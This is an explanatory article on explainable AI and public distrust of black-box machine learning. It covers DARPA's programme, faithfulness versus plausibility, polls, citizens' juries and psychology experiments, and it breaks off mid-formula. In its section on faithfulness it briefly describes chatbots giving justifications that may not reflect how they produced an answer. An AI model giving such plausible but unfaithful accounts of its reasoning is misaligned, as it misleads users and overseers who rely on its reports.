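# Explainable AI and public distrust of black-box machine learning

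## What a black box is and what explainable AI promises

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to give people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs. It deals mostly with machine learning, in which programmers feed a program past examples, and the program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit those examples. The programmers do not write the decision rules themselves. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about people, and often nobody can explain in ordinary terms how a model got from the facts of a case to its output. Such a model is commonly called a black box.

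Suppose a bank uses a short formula to decide on loans, and it refuses a woman one. The formula multiplies each of a few facts about her, such as her debt ratio and her number of late payments, by a fixed number, and the bank compares the total with a pass mark. The facts are the model's features, and the fixed numbers are its coefficients, or weights. A loan officer with a calculator can redo the sum and tell her which item lowered her total most, how far she fell below the pass mark, and how many fewer late payments would have got her the loan. Real credit scoring can work much like this. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an influential critique of the field, Lipton (2016) notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which turns such a weighted sum into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason.

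Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a deep network, a model made of many layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before. The network takes the same facts and produces a score. The officer could print every weight in the network, perhaps millions of them, and still be unable to explain the score to the applicant, because no single weight stands for her late payments or for anything else she would recognise. The bank can tell her the result and which facts it used. To explain more, it needs a separate method, such as one that alters her application a little at a time and records when the output changes. The explanation she gets is an estimate of how the network works, made from outside it.

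### Three sources of opacity

A black box is a system whose outputs a person can see but whose steps from input to output they cannot follow. The same system can therefore be a black box to one person and not to another. If a bank keeps its simple formula secret, an applicant knows as little about it as she would about a neural network.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) describes three sources of this opacity, which Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of computing, distinguished in 2016. The first is secrecy. Owners hide a system to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical training. If a bank published all its code, most applicants still could not read it. The third is complexity. A model fitted to billions of examples, each with thousands of properties, may follow a logic that no human can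 trace.

Each source of opacity has its own remedy. Legislators can cut back secrecy laws or appoint auditors, much as governments already use inspectors to examine medicines. Schools and specialist journalists can help address the lack of training. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the only remedy for complexity is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on parts nobody can follow.

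Explanation methods mainly address a model's complexity. They can also help people without technical training, provided someone writes the explanation for a lay reader. They do very little about secrecy, since an owner who can withhold a model can withhold the explanation too. However, some methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so an outsider who could submit thousands of test applications might work out roughly how a secret model behaves. Ordinary applicants can't do this because they submit only one application.

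### From printed rules to the programmes of 2016

Complexity was much less of a problem in early AI systems. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, ran on hand-written rules, and explaining its advice could be as simple as printing the rule, according to *Methods for Generating Explanations* by Scott, Clancey and colleagues. One rule stated that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer, type WHY again to see the larger goal behind that rule, or type HOW to see the grounds for an earlier conclusion. The feature grew out of a debugging command, as MYCIN's makers recall in *Explanation as a Topic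 of AI Research*, and their later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable system. But the printed rules did not include the medical reasons why their conditions supported their conclusions, which made them poor material for students. Hand-written systems also proved expensive to build and brittle in use, and researchers turned to machine learning, which worked better but was harder to explain, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). With this call for proposals, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, opened the field's best-known programme. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), dates the plan to 2015 and the research to the years from 2017 to 2021.

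### Two routes to an explanation

The bank can keep the formula, or it can keep the network and add a separate method to explain it. The formula is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to read. The added method produces a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output made afterwards because nobody can read the network itself.

DARPA invited work on both. It asked for techniques that learn interpretable models, such as compact rule lists or models of cause and effect. It also wanted "deep explanation", meaning changes to deep networks so that their inner parts correspond to recognisable concepts, or a second network that writes explanations for the first. A third approach was "model induction", in which a program probes any model from outside and infers a simpler approximation of it. The agency funded this range because it believed in an "inherent tension"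 between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning strong on accuracy and decision trees strong on explainability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the programme manager's slides for prospective bidders, presented the tension in a chart that marked explainability as "notional". The chart showed what people in the field assumed and was not based on measurements.

The contrast between a formula and a network also makes interpretability look more fixed than it is. Lipton proposes a strict test in which a person must be able to take the inputs and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A formula with ten features passes, but one with ten thousand fails and might do worse than a compact network. A looser test is whether each part of the model has its own meaning. A formula fails this test if engineers built its features by combining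 raw facts in ways no applicant would recognise. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that gives each word a weight. Researchers had read those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the networks reach their outputs.

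The argument for post-hoc explanation is that the bank gives up no accuracy. Lipton adds that people only ever explain their own decisions this way. A loan officer who explains a refusal doesn't describe what her neurons did, and the process that produces her explanation may be quite separate from the one that produced her decision.

### One decision or the whole model

An applicant refused by a bank wants to know why, while someone who suspects the bank of treating a whole neighbourhood unfairly wants to know how the model treats everyone. If the model is a weighted formula, the weights explain both, because they are the same for every applicant. Explanations of deep networks often cover only a single case and others close to it. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image where changes would most affect the output, and Lipton warns that moving one pixel can give a very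 different map. Another method he describes fits a small linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and that formula may be wrong for the next applicant. Even if each of these explanations is accurate for its own case, together they do not describe the whole model.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. An explanation can have both, either, or neither. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two. For example, if engineers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a model, it will produce the sort of explanation people give, but nothing in its training ties those words to the model's calculation. Similarly, when a chatbot justifies an answer it has already given, the justification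 may not reflect how it produced that answer.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not establish that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish this either, because an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, although none of the highlights accurately describe how the model works.

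A convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how a model reached its output is dangerous where it has legal weight. A judge who reads a defendant's risk score along with convincing reasons that had no part in producing it may be worse off than a judge who gets no reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as persuasiveness that holds whether or not the model was correct, and concludes that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue. Post-hoc methods probably can't be perfectly faithful to the model's calculation, because any shorter account leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, for a given task or kind of input, instead of simply passing or failing a method.

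### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

"Trust" can also be confusing, because it is different from reliance. Most researchers define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals, a definition that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes from the automation researchers Lee and See. Reliance is the behaviour of following the agent's advice. As Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, while someone else may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. People who share an AI's conclusion may also look less closely at its reasoning, according to earlier research reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

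More reliance is not always better. Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls appropriate reliance, means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To accept wrong advice is over-reliance, and to reject right advice is under-reliance. A count of how often people follow the system cannot show which of these is going on. Say that a model gives the right answer, approve or refuse, on 80 loan applications out of 100, and that two officers each overrule it 20 times. One picks the 20 cases at random and ends up with about 68 right decisions. The other picks exactly the model's 20 errors and gets all 100 right. Their rates of agreement with the model are identical. (An officer who never overrules it gets 80, and so beats the one who does it at random.)

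According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), many researchers have used simple agreement with the AI to measure both well-judged trust and well-judged reliance. A better design has people decide alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again, so that the researcher can tell in which direction the advice moved them. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis kept 22 studies that had people make decisions with AI and measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of them used this kind of step-by-step design.

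DARPA's stated aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it makes people trust a bad system less. Gunning planned to score user satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust separately, so the results could show that people found an explanation clear but made no better decisions with it.

### Who wants explanations, and for what

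According to Lipton, people demand explanations when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. The omission differs from one audience to another.

- Developers want to find errors. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real: those patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. Accuracy on past records gives no hint of the danger, whereas a person who can read the model may spot it.
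- Professionals who receive advice want grounds for overruling it. DARPA's call gives the example of an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has picked out some activity for investigation. MYCIN's makers had made the same point about doctors, who carry the moral and legal responsibility for acting on a program's recommendation.
- People on the receiving end of a decision want grounds for appeal. For that, Lipton argues, an explanation has to rest on statements that someone could show to be false, and there has to be a way to change the decision if they are. He found little published work on this in 2016.
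- Regulators want to check a model for discrimination and other unlawful conduct, which overall accuracy does not reveal. They mostly need to know about the whole model.
- The public wants reassurance, and this is the vaguest of the aims. If trust only meant confidence that a model performs well, a good record would be enough. Lipton allows that people may simply feel more at ease with a model they understand, even where the understanding serves no other purpose.

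DARPA aimed its explainable AI programme at an "end user" who has to manage the system, which describes a loan officer better than a loan applicant.

An explanation that serves one of these audiences can work against another. If the bank tells applicants exactly how its formula works, they can use that knowledge to appeal a decision or to game the formula. Lipton gives the example of borrowers who raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. In medicine, developers might win doctors' trust with a transparent model but lose some accuracy that would have helped patients.

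Of the goals of explainable AI, reassurance conflicts most with the others. An explanation that exposes a fault ought to make people more worried, so a company that judges its explanations by how calm they leave its customers has a reason to prefer plausible ones to faithful ones. Lipton warns that developers could come to favor plausible explanations unintentionally, and compares this to college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised racial or gender discrimination. The tension dates back to the start of the field. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's makers listed acceptance and persuasion alongside understanding, debugging and education as reasons for wanting a program to explain itself.

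## Surveys and citizens' juries: what people fear and what they ask for

Most Americans have limited trust in AI in 2026, though the share depends on what they are asked to trust it with. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 US adults for Bentley University between May 4 and 11 and asked, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (wording from Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026*). Only 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat above 2023 and 2024 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level.

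The other two polls asked about the technology itself. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 US adults between March 19 and 23 and asked how much of the time they could trust information that AI generates. About a fifth (21%) said most or almost all of the time, 49% said only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* comes closer to the subject of black boxes, because the researchers asked about decisions. They surveyed 5,154 US adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone, with nobody supervising it, whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or put first in line for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of it altogether.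 (The Rutgers sample was not random, unlike the other two, so its percentages are less certain as estimates for the whole country.)

None of this is evidence that people distrust AI because it is opaque. Someone could understand exactly how a hiring model works and still distrust the company that runs it or worry about her job, as many people do. Gallup found that 79% of respondents expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. In the Rutgers figures, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Opacity can't explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions, so the cause is presumably political.

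Even the survey questions about transparency are mostly about whether organizations disclose their use of AI, rather than whether they explain its decisions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% said businesses are not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. Similar shares of the Rutgers sample want employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them. A bank could meet that demand by adding one line to its refusal letter saying that a model scored the applicant, without giving any reason for the refusal.

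### Where opacity ranks among people's worries

British researchers have asked about opacity more directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 UK residents between October 25 and November 24, 2024. They published the results in March 2025 as the second wave of *How do people feel about AI?* They drew the sample from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. They also recruited extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, whom surveys often miss, and weighted the answers to match the population.

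The survey covered eight uses of AI. For each one, respondents could tick as many concerns as they liked from a list. The table gives the main results for the four uses where difficulty in understanding decisions ranked among the top three concerns.

| Concern | Loan repayment risk | Welfare eligibility | Cancer risk from a scan | Driverless cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to understand how decisions are reached | 54% | 54% | 41% | 57% |
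| Hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 48% | 52% | 50% | 66% |
| Professionals will rely on it too heavily | 57% | 60% | 64% | not listed |
| Less able to consider individual circumstances | 59% | 60% | not listed | not listed |
| Less accurate than a person | 25% | 35% | 23% | 43% |
| Unreliable or causes delays | 23% | 17% | 26% | 69% |

Opacity came third in all four cases, ahead of inaccuracy each time and by a factor of two for loans. So people worry about opacity, and that worry is more than an expectation that the machine will get things wrong.

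But an explanation would only partly address the concerns that ranked higher. For the applicant whose bank refused her a loan, a faithful explanation might reveal that the model ignored the hospital stay during which she missed payments, but it would not make the model consider her illness. Explanations may do more to reduce over-reliance on the model, since they give a loan officer some grounds for overruling it. Testing whether officers then overrule the right cases requires experiments rather than surveys.

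Opacity's exact rank also depends on which concerns the researchers listed. For mental health chatbots, 44% chose opacity, behind six other concerns, including isolation and misleading advice. The lists for police facial recognition, robotic care assistants and general-purpose chatbots did not include opacity.

When the researchers asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, allowing them to choose several options, 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions, and 61% chose information on how AI systems had made decisions about them. Appeals and explanations are hard to separate in practice, because an applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused her has little to put in an appeal. Some of the 61% may want the explanation for its own sake and others may want it to help them challenge a decision, but the survey does not distinguish between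 the two groups.

All three figures are higher than in the first wave, conducted in late 2022. For that wave, *How do people feel about AI?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain, of whom 62% chose laws, 59% appeals and 54% explanations. The two samples differ somewhat (the first left out Northern Ireland), and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that comparisons between them indicate trends but do not prove a change.

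### Explanation against accuracy in the UK survey

Ticking "explanations" on a list costs nothing. Both waves therefore also had a question in which an explanation came at a price. The researchers told respondents that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how a system made a decision. Respondents then chose the statement closest to their own view:

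- Accuracy matters more than providing an explanation.
- In some circumstances there should be an explanation, even if it makes the decision less accurate.
- There should always be an explanation, even if it makes all AI decisions less accurate.
- People, and not computers, should take every decision and be able to explain it to whoever it affects.

In 2024, only 8% of respondents put accuracy first. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that 62% think a decision should always come with an explanation, and concludes that the public strongly prefers explanations to accuracy.

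I would read the 62% more cautiously if it stood alone, because it includes the 37% who chose the last statement.

Those respondents chose to have no AI decision at all rather than a less accurate AI system that explains itself, and some of them may believe that people decide more accurately anyway. Subtracting them leaves about 25% who would accept lower accuracy every time in return for an explanation. The first wave was similar: 10% put accuracy first, 26% wanted an explanation in some circumstances, 22% always wanted one and 31% wanted humans to decide. Having humans decide, which avoids the trade-off, was the most popular answer in both years.

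Answers also varied by age. In 2024, people aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even at the cost of accuracy, while people aged 55 and over most often wanted humans to decide. In the first wave, only 8% to 12% of people in each age group put accuracy first.

### Seven studies in which accuracy won

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a group of psychologists and computer scientists (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from seven studies with 2,475 participants in the US and UK. They told participants that an AI is "explainable" if someone can explain its decisions in non-technical terms. That definition covers both a readable formula and a good post-hoc account of a deep network, so the results don't show whether people would prefer one to the other.

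In the early studies, participants rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The average was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 in samples that matched the US and UK populations by age, gender and race. Ratings varied a lot depending on what the AI was used for. In the first study, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between an AI that decided by itself and one that only made a recommendation to a person, which is a little surprising given how strongly the Rutgers respondents objected to AI making the final decision.

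Nussberger and colleagues suspected that the ratings depended on the stakes (how much the decision matters to someone's welfare) and on scarcity (whether there is enough of the good for everyone). Scarcity might matter because people want to check that whoever hands out a scarce good does so fairly. High stakes and scarcity usually occur together in real applications, so the researchers wrote scenarios that separated them, covering five cases: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. Each case had four versions. In the vaccine case, the flu was either mild or deadly and the supply either plentiful or very limited. The 84 participants rated explainability as more important when the stakes were high and, separately, when the good was scarce. The effect of stakes was about a third of a standard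 deviation, and that of scarcity about a fifth.

The last three studies brought in accuracy:

- In Study 3A, 261 people rated the importance of explainability for four separate models that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average stayed at 3.72 or above for every model.
- In Study 3B, 112 people had to give up one thing for the other. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The average position was 0.36 points towards accuracy from the midpoint.
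- In Study 3C, 1,344 people used the same slider, but each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The average was 0.32 points towards accuracy.

People favoured accuracy even more strongly when the stakes were high and the good was scarce, the same conditions in which participants in the earlier study had cared most about explanations. Nussberger and colleagues warn that the public may be willing to take on "intellectual debt" where it is most dangerous. The term comes from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and means accepting answers now and leaving the understanding for later.

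The direction of these results is clear, but the effects are modest. The reported statistics imply that the average answer in both slider studies was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many individual answers probably fell on the explainable side. High stakes moved answers further towards accuracy by only 0.12 standard deviations in Study 3B and 0.06 in Study 3C, and scarcity did so by 0.09 and 0.03. The researchers call the effects in Study 3C extremely small, and the effect of scarcity was no longer significant in a further experiment that did not mention how much stakes and scarcity could vary. The evidence supports the claim that people lean towards accuracy when it conflicts with explainability, but there is much weaker support for the claim that they do so most when the stakes are highest.

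The slider was also a problem because one end was an AI that is "not at all accurate", which hardly anyone would want, however well its decisions were explained. The instructions defined accuracy in terms of making fewer "mistakes", and Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that this word may have inflated the preference for accuracy.

### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury gives members of the public several days to hear and question expert witnesses and discuss a policy problem before voting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day juries of 18 people each, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The organisers chose jurors to resemble the population of England in age,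 gender, ethnicity, education, employment and prior comfort with automated decisions. Of the 36 jurors, 23 had said beforehand that they were not very or not at all comfortable with full automation.

The jurors chose between three systems. The first was an expert system, which works from explicit rules, as MYCIN did. It gave full explanations but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It was as accurate as a human expert and gave partial explanations, showing which variables mattered but not how. The third was a deep learning system that was more accurate than a human expert but gave no explanation. Jurors voted separately on four scenarios, and the table shows their votes.

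| Scenario | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the healthcare scenarios, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation. They said that accuracy would save lives and that stroke patients rarely ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis. In the kidney transplant scenario, one group compared getting a match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors also thought that better matching would waste fewer organs.

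Outside healthcare, jurors saw different uses for an explanation. A rejected job applicant could learn what to improve. Accuracy also mattered less to jurors in hiring, because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could start a conversation with the offender and help with rehabilitation. Jurors also suspected that records of past hiring and policing were more biased than medical data, and they wanted to be able to find the bias and challenge it. But some argued that human recruiters and police officers are biased and that a machine might correct them.

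The lottery comparison only works for the patient who gets the kidney. A patient whom the system passes over is in much the same position as the woman whose bank refused her a loan, and might well want to know why. A few jurors raised this sort of problem. One complained that there would be "no recourse when something goes wrong", and another that the data would favour people who were already healthier. But most seem to have thought about the kidney system from the point of view of the people it helps, and about the hiring and justice systems from the point of view of the people they turn down or punish. If so, part of the gap between healthcare and the rest may come from whether jurors imagined a good or bad outcome, though the juries were not designed to test this.

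The witnesses may have added to the effect. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who use such systems, but not from anyone subject to the systems' decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation. The sample is also tiny, and the two juries disagreed on hiring. The Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one.

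Later writers have sometimes oversimplified the result. In their first report, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute cite these juries as finding that people put explainability ahead of accuracy. That matches the criminal justice votes but contradicts the two medical ones.

### Why the answers differ

The results probably differ mainly because the UK surveys let people choose to have a human make the decision, which was the most popular answer, while the slider and the jury ballot had no such option. The Quinnipiac poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both. This suggests that some of the apparent demand for explanation is a demand for a person to be involved. It does not show that people would sacrifice accuracy,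 because many may assume that a doctor and a machine together do better than either alone.

The accuracy people would give up for an explanation was also more concrete in some designs than in others. In the UK survey, "less accurate" could mean one extra error in a thousand or one in three. Jurors knew whether each system was better or worse than a human expert, and they had a particular stroke patient or job applicant in mind. The slider participants also had particular cases, but the loss at the far end of the slider was total. It makes sense that people defend explanations most firmly when they can't see what they would lose. Similarly, University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes research on government permit applications in which cost and accuracy seemed to influence people more than transparency or human oversight did.

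The UK question also covered every use of AI, and the juries suggest that a question that broad has no single answer. Two respondents with identical views could tick different boxes if one was thinking of parole and the other of cancer scans.

It is harder to say what difference the time to deliberate made. Survey respondents and slider participants answered within minutes, whereas jurors had days to hear evidence and argue. Only 8 of 36 jurors chose the most accurate system in criminal justice, which suggests that deliberation did not simply teach people to value accuracy. Nobody gave the jurors the survey question before and after the five days, so we cannot separate the effect of deliberation from that of the scenarios. The dates also differ, since the juries met in 2019 and the slider studies ran in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and British concern about AI has risen since.

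In all three designs, participants had to assume that explanation reduces accuracy, which both research teams acknowledge is not always true. Where it doesn't, people can have both, and the disagreement matters much less. Of the 36 jurors, 25 thought it was not very or not at all important for a stroke patient to get an explanation.

### What people say and what they do

All of these results describe attitudes to AI, which are a poor guide to behaviour. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most of the time or more. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. Some of them have little choice, since 31% of employed respondents said their job requires them to use it. People can also rely on opaque systems without trusting them. For example, someone who tells a pollster that every decision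 needs an explanation may still take the first loan on offer from a lender that gives none.

Many respondents were also judging systems they had never heard of. Only 24% of the UK sample knew that lenders use AI to assess whether people will repay a loan, and 18% knew about its use in welfare decisions. Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes rather than real choices because few deployed systems yet differed in how explainable they were. They also left out the outcome of each decision. People might value an explanation quite differently after a refusal, which is when most applicants would ask for one.

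A survey also cannot show whether people would understand the explanations they ask for. The Rutgers University researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents, but daily users got only 49% of the statements right, compared with 48% for the whole sample.

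## Psychological experiments: why opacity causes distrust

People overestimate how well they understand the decisions of doctors, judges and recruiters, just as the daily AI users in the Rutgers survey overestimated their grasp of AI. Psychologists have found that this overconfidence about human decisions helps explain why opaque algorithms bother people more than opaque humans do. Surveys can show that people who distrust AI also complain that they can't follow it, but not whether one causes the other. To test that, researchers have to change how well people feel they understand a system, keep everything else the same, and see whether their willingness to use it changes.

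### A doctor's diagnosis and an algorithm's

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people. The researchers preregistered all five, putting their plans on record before they collected the data.

The first experiment used a standard test for the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people, for example, think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Some participants rated how well they understood how a doctor checks skin scans for cancer, and others rated how well they understood how an algorithm does it. They then wrote down the steps and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell further for the doctor, so people had overestimated their understanding more for the doctor than for the algorithm. In the next two experiments, people again believed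 they understood human providers' decisions better than algorithms' decisions.

The last two experiments tested whether this affects what people intend to do. Some participants saw a short visual explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis, and others saw none. One explanation showed the algorithm comparing a photo of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. Without an explanation, people were more willing to use the doctor than the algorithm, by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.08 in the other. With an explanation, those gaps shrank to 0.01 and 0.58. People became more willing to use the algorithm and no less willing to use the doctor.

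The researchers then bought Google search ads for a real skin cancer app. One ad stated only that the app's algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that the algorithm compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. Google displayed the ads 14,013 times in all. People clicked on the first ad 3.29% of the time and on the second 6.36%.

The few extra words that doubled the click rate may have done more than explain, because an app that checks shape, size and colour also sounds more thorough. Clicking on an ad is a much smaller commitment than accepting a diagnosis. The bigger limitation is that all these results concern how well people *feel* they understand, so a plausible but inaccurate explanation might have worked as well as an accurate one. If the algorithm is a deep network, it does not look anything up in a library of moles, and someone who has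 studied the diagram knows little about its actual calculation.

The pattern seems to extend beyond diagnosis. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* examined the preparation of intravenous drugs and found that patients felt they understood an AI service less well than a human one. It suggests this may be why they trusted the AI service less.

### Why opaque humans trouble people less

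Judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain how they reached a decision. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked why this bothers people less than unexplained decisions by algorithms. They first confirmed the difference in three experiments with about 200 people each, in which respondents rated how far a decision-maker should have to explain its decisions. According to the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, respondents demanded more explanation from an algorithm than from a human in criminal sentencing (by 0.59 standard deviations), hiring (0.73) and medical imaging (0.36).

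In three larger experiments with about 400 people each, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how well they felt they understood the way a person or algorithm decides. Some gave their rating straight away. Others first had to explain the decision process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they didn't know.

| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
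| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge or algorithm assessing risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter or algorithm reviewing video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist or algorithm reading MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process removed most of the gap for judges and radiologists and more than half of it for recruiters. Individual ratings varied widely, and the extra drop for humans accounted for only about 2% to 3% of the variation.

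Bonezzi and colleagues think that people get this false sense of understanding by projection, imagining how they would make the decision themselves and assuming that another human does it in much the same way. People are less inclined to assume this of an algorithm. To test the idea, the researchers told half of 400 respondents that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and the other half that ordinary people are very bad at it. Neither statement gave any information about judges or algorithms, yet the first group rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64 and the second at 3.76, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The two groups rated their understanding of the algorithm almost identically (3.96 and 3.99).

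Another 400 people took part in an experiment about radiologists. When respondents first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, their rating of how well they felt they understood one fell from 4.17 to 3.25, again by about half a standard deviation, to roughly the same level as for the algorithm. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm did not significantly change how well they felt they understood it.

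There are two reasons to be cautious about the explaining task. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) reports that explaining something unrelated can also expose the illusion of understanding, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. The algorithm's ratings also started lower, so they had less room to fall. These problems matter less for the evidence on projection, because the ratings of judges and radiologists changed before anyone had to explain anything.

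A different objection is that people may have good reasons to trust a judge they don't understand. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, points out that becoming a judge takes years of competition, and suggests that people see a successful career as a sign of sound judgement. A good enough track record might similarly reassure them about an algorithm.

Bonezzi and colleagues worry that society may lose out if it demands more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate humans. Young replies that someone would first have to show that the algorithms are more accurate in hiring, healthcare and punishment. Even if they are, there is a case for holding them to a higher standard, because a faulty screening model can turn away applicants at every company that buys it and so harm far more people than one prejudiced recruiter.

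### When the offer of an explanation is enough

*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that people who merely believed they could look up an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it better, even if they never opened the explanation. The researchers attribute this to a sense of empowerment. The effect depended partly on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively, and it could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

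A bank could therefore add a link marked "How we decided" to its refusal letters and gain some of the benefit even from applicants who never click on it, whether the page behind the link was faithful, merely plausible or nearly empty. This makes it hard to measure how well an explanation works by asking customers whether they feel better informed.

### Opaque advice that people prefer

People often favor unexplained algorithms from the start, which suggests that opacity alone does not put them off. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph, then guess again after seeing advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the true weight. Some people read that it was the average of earlier participants' guesses, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses.

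The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

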